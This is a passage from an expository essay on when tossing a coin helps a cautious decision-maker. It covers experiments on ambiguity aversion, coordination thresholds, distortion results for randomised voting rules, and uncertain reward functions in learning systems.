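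Timing is also less clear than with an urn. The ball already has a colour when the coin is tossed, but a person's tastes may still be forming. Cerreia-Vioglio lists future tastes among the things a cautious person may be unsure about, along with the value of outcomes and their own attitude to risk. Tastes that form after the toss can depend on it. A person who lets a coin choose between the army and the priesthood might come to like whichever career they got, and then both sides of the coin turn out well. Or they might always long for the other career, and then both sides turn out badly and the coin is worth 0. The usual calculation of 1/2 assumes that the true utility function doesn't depend on how the coin lands.

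### Experiments with urns and coins

If Raiffa's argument describes how people think, those who dislike unknown odds should like tossing a coin between two bets with unknown odds. Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler tested this in 2011 and found that subjects who were averse to uncertainty were no more inclined than others to randomise, and some seemed to dislike it. In Saito's model, a low δ would explain why these subjects saw no benefit in the coin, but not why some would rather avoid it.

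Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, studied random draws made by the experimenters. In many experiments, subjects answer several questions and are paid for one picked at random, which can give cautious subjects the hedge Raiffa described. The 434 subjects in this study chose between two bags, each holding two poker chips. The known bag held one red chip and one blue chip, while each chip in the unknown bag could be either colour. A winning bet paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one, so anyone who chose the known bag gave up a little money to avoid the unknown odds.

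In the control group, 84 subjects picked a colour and then chose a bag for that colour. The other 350 chose a bag for each colour, and a die roll determined which colour counted. By choosing the unknown bag for both colours, they could guarantee themselves an even chance of winning €10.20, whatever chips were in it.

About 50% of the control group chose the known bag, but in the four other groups only 25–29% did so consistently. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the subjects who disliked unknown odds treated the die as a hedge, while the other half considered each question separately.

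The order of events made little difference. In two of the groups, the die was rolled before the subjects chose, and the result stayed in a sealed envelope. In the other two, the die was rolled after the chips were drawn. If subjects had judged each result of the die separately when the roll came first, the first two groups should have chosen the known bag more often than the other two, but they didn't. A follow-up study filled the unknown bag only after the die roll, which should make the hedge useless according to the timing arguments of Saito and of Ke and Zhang. Even so, fewer subjects avoided the unknown odds than in the control condition.

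Subjects in the control group could have picked their colour by tossing a coin in their heads, which would have given them an even chance of winning €10.20. About half of them took the known bag instead. In the follow-up, filling the bag after subjects had decided made the mental coin useless as a hedge, but there was no evidence that this changed their choices. People may accept a hedge that the experimenter offers without thinking to make one themselves.

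Kuzmics and colleagues explained a similar bet to students by video and found that clarifying the problem moved choices towards what theories of uncertainty aversion predict. They take this to support the view that people find such behaviour appealing on reflection. But the two videos differed in how often they led students to choose the coin, so reflection alone may not settle how to judge a toss.

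All these subjects were unsure about colours, not about their own utility functions. Experiments with known odds come closer to capturing doubt about one's own utility function. In 2017, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people to choose between lotteries and repeated the same question several times in a row, after telling them it would be repeated. A large majority gave different answers. A person who knows their own tastes has little reason to do this, unless the options are equally good. Someone who is unsure which lottery they prefer can vary their answers to randomize between the two, since the experimenters pay for only one randomly selected answer.

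Older experiments point less clearly in the same direction. Cerreia-Vioglio discusses Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho's review of twenty experiments that tested whether people consider a mixture of two equally good lotteries as good as each of them. Almost all the experiments found consistent violations, but most of the violations fitted a taste for mixing in only half of the experiments.

A taste for mixing can come from optimism about known odds as well as from pessimism about one's utility function. In rank-dependent utility, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out, people who give extra weight to the better outcomes like to mix equally good lotteries. Choices between sure and risky prizes help separate the two explanations. Several studies have found that departures from expected utility like those Kahneman and Tversky observed become much rarer when neither option is certain. This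 fits cautious expected utility, in which people are cautious about anything except a sure amount.

None of these experiments directly tests the objection from the safe option. A direct test would let people choose a coin toss over a safe option, show them the result, and then offer them the safe option again. If many of them switched, that would show that they reapply their criterion after the toss, but not that they are right to do so.

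## When does each criterion suit a cautious decision-maker?

### How good is the prior?

A decision-maker with a reliable prior over the utility functions can maximise expected utility and ignore both kinds of worst case. In the coordination game, the prior only has to be roughly right about how often u comes very close to 1, because a fixed threshold of 1 fails there.

Suppose the partners believe u is uniform between 0 and 2 and therefore fix their threshold at 1, but u actually varies much less. The table shows their expected regret for ε = 0.01, along with that of the shared random threshold, which is uniform between 0.9 and 1.1.

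| u is actually uniform between | Fixed threshold at 1 | Shared random threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 |
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| 0.97 and 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.039 |
| 0.99 and 1.01 | 0.33 | 0.036 |

In the second row, the partners think u has a 10% chance of being within 0.1 of 1, but it is always that close. The fixed threshold still does slightly better. Their mistake significantly worsens their results only when u clusters around 1 about as tightly as their observations do.

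The partners should therefore ask whether anything pushes u towards the point where X and Y are equally good. This can happen without an enemy. For example, a supplier who sells the equipment for Y has a reason to raise the price until buyers only just prefer Y.

Some people have only a rough prior. Manski mentions planners who can only bound the probabilities, and who judge each action by the lowest average welfare those bounds allow. In the two-option example, suppose a person is sure the probability of u_A is between 0.6 and 0.8. Option A is then worth at least 0.6, while a fair coin is worth only 0.5. If the probability could be as low as 0.4, A guarantees only 0.4 and the coin is better. A rough prior is enough if every probability it allows favours the same option.

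### Could an opponent learn the draw?

Against an opponent, the random number R helps the partners only while it stays secret, and they may not know whether their source is secure. Suppose an opponent chooses u to maximise their regret and learns the draw with probability s. With ε = 0.01, a fixed threshold at 1 has a regret of about 0.50 whatever the opponent learns. The random threshold has a regret of 0.047 if the draw stays secret, and 0.525 on average if it leaks. The random threshold is therefore better if

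0.047(1 − s) + 0.525s < 0.50,

which is true for any s below about 95%. The partners don't need much confidence in their security, because a leaked threshold is hardly worse than a fixed one.

If u is already fixed, the partners can even publish R, because u can no longer depend on the draw. They may still not know u, just as a doctor may not know how much a patient will mind a side effect.

### One round or a hundred

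An average over draws predicts the outcome better when there are many draws. Suppose u is 1 and ε is 0.01. The partners can mismatch only if their threshold falls between 0.99 and 1.01, which is a tenth of its range. When it does, they mismatch a third of the time on average, which comes to 1/30 of all rounds, or about 3.3%.

If the partners play 100 rounds with u fixed at 1 and a fresh draw each time, the rounds are independent. The number of mismatches has a mean of 100/30 ≈ 3.3 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 1/30 × 29/30) ≈ 1.8. The partners mismatch between one and seven times in about 95% of such series.

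If they reuse a single draw, the average is the same but the spread is very different. Nine times out of ten, the threshold lies outside the critical range and they never mismatch. Otherwise, they mismatch at the same rate in every round, and if the threshold is 1, that rate is one half.

| Mismatches in 100 rounds | Fresh draw each round | One draw for all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.3 | 3.3 |
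| Standard deviation | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| Chance of none | 3% | 90% |
| Chance of more than 10 | 0.05% | 9% |
| Chance of more than 40 | practically 0 | 4% |

With fresh draws, someone who fears the worst draw has to imagine that all 100 thresholds fall in the critical range, which has a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Such pessimism is hard to justify if they trust the source. With a single draw, they only have to imagine one event with a probability of 10%.

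But fresh draws are riskier if a single mismatch would end the partnership, because the partners then need 100 matches in a row. Their chance of this is 90% with one draw and 3% with fresh draws. Always choosing X is even safer than using one draw because it never leads to a mismatch. The partners lose nothing by it when u is 1, but they lose 1 per round when u is 2.

Utilities are supposed to include how bad a permanent loss is, so a choice that can't be repeated or reversed doesn't in itself call for worst-case reasoning, though it is often thought to. If a mismatch really has a utility of 0, a 3.3% chance of one lowers expected utility by 0.033, whether the partners play once or many times. Playing only once is a reason to fear the worst draw if the utilities leave something out, such as later opportunities that a failure would destroy, but the partners can then correct the utilities and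 still average over the draw.

Repetition can also help people who don't trust lotteries. The partners could agree on a schedule of 100 thresholds from 0.901 to 1.099, spaced 0.002 apart, and use each one once instead of drawing thresholds at random. If u stays at 1, only ten of these thresholds are in the critical range, so the partners expect about 3.4 mismatches and can never have more than ten. The schedule works as long as u doesn't change in step with it. An opponent who knows the schedule and can change u every round will set u equal to each threshold in turn, and the partners will mismatch half the time.

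### Many people and one draw

Reusing a draw across people has the same effect as reusing it across rounds. If 1,000 pairs of partners face the same u and take R from the same public source, either nearly all of them will do well or nearly all will be at risk.

A planner who is responsible for many people can often divide them between the options. Manski points out that choosing an option with probability δ is mathematically the same as assigning a fraction δ of a large population to it. Suppose a doctor has 1,000 similar patients and two treatments, one worth 1 to each patient and the other worth 0, and doesn't know which is which. Tossing one coin to choose a treatment for everybody gives an expected utility of 1/2 per patient, but half the time every patient gets the useless treatment. Giving each treatment to 500 patients guarantees an average of 1/2.

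The split therefore satisfies a doctor who fears the worst draw as well as the worst utility function. It also shows which treatment works, so the doctor can treat later patients better. Splitting is impossible when everyone has to get the same option, as when a country elects a president.

### Voting rules that see only rankings

Researchers have measured the value of a lottery most precisely for elections. A ballot may show how a voter ranks the options, but not how strongly they feel. A voting rule therefore has to choose without knowing the voters' utilities, and its designer can guard against the worst utilities that fit the rankings.

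Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced a measure of this, called distortion, in 2006. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total utility to the expected total utility of the rule's choice, across all rankings and all utilities consistent with them. A perfect rule would have a distortion of 1. Since distortion averages over the rule's own lottery, it applies the criterion "worst utility, average draw" to a ratio instead of to regret. Researchers usually assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1, which puts all voters on a common scale.

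Suppose one voter prefers a to b and another prefers b to a. If the rule picks a, the worst case is that the first voter values both options at 1/2, while the second values b at 1 and a at 0. The total utility is then 1/2 for a and 3/2 for b, a ratio of 3. Picking b can be equally bad. Choosing by a fair coin gives an expected total of 1 whatever the utilities are, and neither option can total more than 3/2, so the ratio is at most 1.5.

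A less even election shows how differently the criteria can behave. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a and 40% prefer b.

| Rule | Worst ratio if b is really better | Worst ratio if a is really better |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick a | 2.33 | 1 |
| Always pick b | 1 | 4 |
| Pick a with probability 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.48 |

The ratio of 2.33 arises if a's supporters are indifferent between the options and b's supporters care only about b. Per voter, the totals are then 0.3 for a and 0.7 for b. The lottery in the last row has the lowest possible distortion, but it lets the less popular option win 43% of the time. Someone who assumes the worst about both the utilities and the draw would pick a, because the lottery might land on b, whose total utility can be as low as a quarter of a's. Someone who averages over utilities would usually pick a too, because more voters prefer it. Only someone who assumes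 the worst about utilities but averages over the lottery's draws would choose the lottery.

In both examples, the worst case has each voter either caring about a single option or valuing both equally. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, that every lottery has a worst case in which each voter values their top few options equally and all the others at 0. This leaves few enough cases for a computer to find the exact distortion of many rules when there are up to five options.

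Scoring rules award points to an option according to its position on each ballot. A deterministic scoring rule picks the option with the most points, and a randomised one picks each option with probability proportional to its points.

| Number of options | Best deterministic scoring rule | Best randomised scoring rule | No randomised rule can be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.87 | 1.84 |
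| 4 | 8.33 | 2.19 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 2.47 | 2.30 |

The deterministic figures come from a search over a fine grid, so slightly better rules may exist. Still, with five options, a lottery reduces the worst-case ratio by a factor of more than four.

The designer's choice of lottery also matters. With five options, choosing a random voter's favourite has a distortion of 4. The harmonic rule, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, has a distortion of 2.68. The "golden rule", which adds the same small bonus to each of these scores, has a distortion of 3.17, even though it has the best guarantee of any randomised scoring rule when the number of options is very large.

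The advantage of lotteries grows with the number of options, m. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) states that the lowest possible distortion for deterministic rules grows in proportion to m². Craig Boutilier and colleagues proved in 2015 that for randomised rules it must grow at least in proportion to √m. The Stable Lottery Rule, described in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022), matches this growth rate with a distortion of at most 2√m, which is 20 for 100 options.

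### When the utilities are distances

Lotteries matter less when the utilities have more structure. In metric voting, voters and options are points in a space, and the distance between a voter and an option measures how bad the option is for that voter. The rule uses only each voter's ranking of the options by distance. Distortion is the expected average distance from the voters to the rule's choice, divided by the lowest average distance from the voters to any option.

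Suppose that a and b are 4 km apart and two voters disagree about which is better. The first may live at a and the second halfway between a and b. The voters' average distance is then 1 km to a and 3 km to b. In the mirror image, it is 3 km to a and 1 km to b. Whichever option a deterministic rule picks may therefore be three times as far away on average as the other. A fair coin gives an expected average distance of 2 km in both cases, twice the minimum.

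Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in 2020 that some deterministic rule keeps distortion to at most 3, however many voters and options there are. Choosing a random voter's favourite also achieves 3, and for years nobody found a lottery that did better. A rule published in 2024 reached 2.753, and two independent papers reached 2.5 in 2026 before Shah's result of 2.1441. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives the best figure as of September 2026, 2.1248. No rule can get below 2.11264.

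These recent rules come from two-player games. In one, the first player draws two candidates from a lottery, the second names a challenger, and a random voter picks their favourite of the three. The minimax theorem guarantees that some lottery gives every challenger at most a 1/3 chance of winning. Drawing the election winner from this lottery gives a distortion of 7/3. Shah starts from lotteries of this kind, as do Cai and colleagues, who obtain 2.1248 by changing how the game rewards the challenger.

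A community that dislikes lotteries therefore gives up much less by avoiding them if distances describe its voters well. Its worst-case ratio is then 3 with a deterministic rule, compared with about 2.1 with a lottery. If the community knows only that each voter's utilities add up to 1, the ratios for five options are about 11.4 and 2.5.

### When the utilities have a known distribution

Boutilier and colleagues also showed in 2015 that if voters' utilities come from a known distribution that treats all options alike, the best rule is a deterministic scoring rule. It gives each voter's k-th choice points equal to the average utility that a voter gets from their k-th choice. With three options and utilities that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, these averages are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Because the scores are evenly spaced, the rule selects the same winner as the Borda count, which gives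 2, 1 and 0 points.

With only two options, the designer doesn't need to know the distribution of utilities. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) proves that majority rule maximises expected total utility for any distribution, as long as all the utilities are independent draws from it. The paper also shows that deterministic rules do as well as randomised ones in this setting.

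For more options, they propose binomial voting, a rule for people who believe utilities follow a distribution but don't know which one. With three options, the rule gives 7, 4 and 1 points. If the utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their median is ν, it achieves at least ν/2 of the highest possible expected total. For a median of 1/2, this is only a quarter, but the rule needs neither a lottery nor knowledge of the distribution.

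All these results assume that the supporters of different options feel equally strongly on average. In the 60–40 election, the majority's choice was bad when the minority cared intensely and the majority hardly cared. Such a difference is very unlikely in a large electorate if utilities are independent draws from one distribution, but it can easily happen if, for example, the vote is about building a road through the minority's homes. The designer should therefore check whether strength of feeling might depend on which side people are on. If it might, and nobody can say how much, guarding against the worst utilities makes more sense.

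*Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) extends the result to designers who care about how utility is distributed between voters. It considers a family of welfare measures that includes total utility and measures that give more weight to voters who do badly. For each measure, it finds a scoring rule that is nearly optimal in large elections, even compared with randomised rules. Concern for the worst-off voters therefore changes how many points each position should get, but isn't by itself a reason to use a lottery.

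Gonczarowski and colleagues imagine a policy maker who picks a voting rule that does well on average across future elections. After one election, a news outlet might look at the ballots and report that the winner was probably a poor choice. To avoid this, the policy maker wants a guarantee for every possible set of ballots, but can average over the utilities because these never become public. According to *Beyond the worst case* (2023), the resulting measure always lies between average distortion and worst-case distortion.

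The same reasoning applies to lotteries. The result of a draw is usually public, so officials may have to defend a bad result even if the lottery was the best available. This gives them a practical reason to care about bad draws even when they trust the odds.

### Penalising bad draws

Two rules can have the same distortion even if one of them occasionally makes a disastrous choice. In *Random Dictators with a Random Referee*, Fain, Goel and colleagues (2018) therefore define squared distortion, which squares the ratio of the chosen option's cost to the best option's cost before averaging over the lottery. An option with ten times the cost of the best one counts as 100.

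Suppose 99 voters live at a and one voter lives 100 km away at b. The voters' average distance is 1 km from a and 99 km from b. If the rule picks a random voter's favourite, it picks b with probability 1%.

| Rule | Chance of picking b | Average ratio | Average squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random voter's favourite | 1% | 1.98 | 99 |
| Random Referee | 0.03% | 1.03 | 3.9 |

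Fain and colleagues propose Random Referee, a rule that asks two random voters for their favourites and lets a third choose between them. It can pick b here only if the distant voter is drawn at least twice.

The squared distortion of Random Referee is provably at most 21. If a rule asks each voter only for their top few choices, its squared distortion grows at least in proportion to the number of options. When this was proved, the main alternative was the Copeland rule, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head contests. It is deterministic and has a distortion of 5, so its squared distortion is 25. Deterministic rules discovered since have a distortion of 3, so their squared distortion is 9. A designer who wants to limit bad draws and can collect full rankings now does better with one of these rules. Random Referee is still useful when there are too many options to rank, because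 it asks only three voters.

A lottery can still be the better choice when bad draws are penalised. In the example of the two voters who disagree, the cost of the coin's choice is either equal to the lowest cost or three times as high, so its average squared ratio to the lowest cost is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, compared with 9 for a deterministic rule. *Concentration of Distortion* (2020) extends the analysis to higher powers, which penalise bad draws more heavily. The k-th root of the average k-th power of the coin's ratio is 2 for k = 1, about 2.24 for k = 2 and about 2.80 for k = 10. It approaches 3 as k grows, and in that limit the coin is no better than a deterministic rule.

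### Keeping the lottery but limiting bad draws

A decision-maker can also restrict a lottery to options that are each acceptable on their own. Suppose two heirs must share five equally valuable paintings. Tossing a coin for the whole collection is fair in expectation but leaves one heir with nothing. If each heir takes two paintings and they toss a coin for the fifth, each still expects 2.5 paintings, and neither gets fewer than two. Researchers who study fair division call such arrangements "best of both worlds" because they are fair before the draw and nearly fair after it.

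The same approach can work for unknown utility functions. Suppose the two-option example also includes two compromises, D and E.

| Choice | Utility under u_A | Utility under u_B | Worst case after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin between A (1 or 0) and B (0 or 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin between D (0.7 or 0.25) and E (0.25 or 0.7) | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.25 |

The second coin has slightly lower expected utility but a much better worst draw. It may also remove the temptation to abandon the result after the toss. If a safe option is worth 0.2, a pessimist who has drawn A will want to switch to it, but one who has drawn D or E will not.

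This approach helps little in the coordination game. The partners can exclude the worst thresholds by drawing from a narrower range, but every threshold still has a regret of at least 0.5 at some u. The table shows the trade-off for ε = 0.01.

| Range of the shared threshold | Largest regret, averaged over draws | Largest regret on the worst draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.047 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.074 | 0.54 |
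| 0.97 to 1.03 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Always 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Halving the range improves the worst draw by only about 0.04, but it raises the average regret by more than half. Partners who care at all about the average have little reason to do this.

In voting, a designer can limit how much a lottery leaves to chance. In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) describe a rule that uses the ballots to make a list of candidates, then picks one of them with equal probability. The rule's distortion is below 3, but only by a small constant. The list has a fixed maximum length, regardless of the size of the election, and everyone can inspect it before the draw. This makes the lottery easier to check but doesn't rule out a bad result, since some candidates on the list may be poor choices.

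Another approach allows bad draws but gives them more weight. For example, the partners could average their regret over only the worst tenth of draws. This kind of measure is called conditional value-at-risk, and *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink, 2022) lists it among the alternatives to expected utility.

For the 100 rounds at u = 1, this measure clearly separates the two ways of drawing a threshold. With fresh draws, the partners mismatch about 7.6 times on average in the worst 5% of series. If they reuse one draw, they mismatch about 46 times on average with the worst 5% of thresholds. The overall average doesn't separate the two methods, because it is 3.3 mismatches for both. The single worst case doesn't separate them well either, because the partners could in principle mismatch in all 100 rounds with either method.

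The percentage of worst outcomes to average over has to suit the problem. In a single round at u = 1, the partners have a 3.3% chance of a mismatch. Mismatches make up two thirds of the worst 5% of outcomes but all of the worst 1%, so an average over the worst 1% doesn't reflect how rare they are.

### Learning systems with uncertain rewards

A learning system may also be unsure of its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour. Cai and colleagues, who found the voting rule with a distortion of 2.1248, note that combining people's preferences has become important in systems that learn from human comparisons. Like ballots, these comparisons show what a person prefers but not by how much, so many reward functions may fit the same data. Suppose ten equally likely reward functions fit. A bold plan scores 10 under nine of them and −40 under the tenth, while a modest plan scores 4 under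 all ten. The bold plan has the higher average, 5 compared with 4, but the modest plan has the better worst case and the higher average over the worst two functions, 4 compared with −15. Tossing a coin between the plans doesn't help a pessimist here, because the modest plan is better under the tenth function, the one they fear. A coin can help if each plan scores badly under a different reward function. A developer running thousands of copies of the system should then normally let each copy toss its own coin, so that one unlucky toss doesn't affect them all. If the copies must act alike to succeed, as the partners in the coordination game do, they need to share the toss and accept the risk of failing together.
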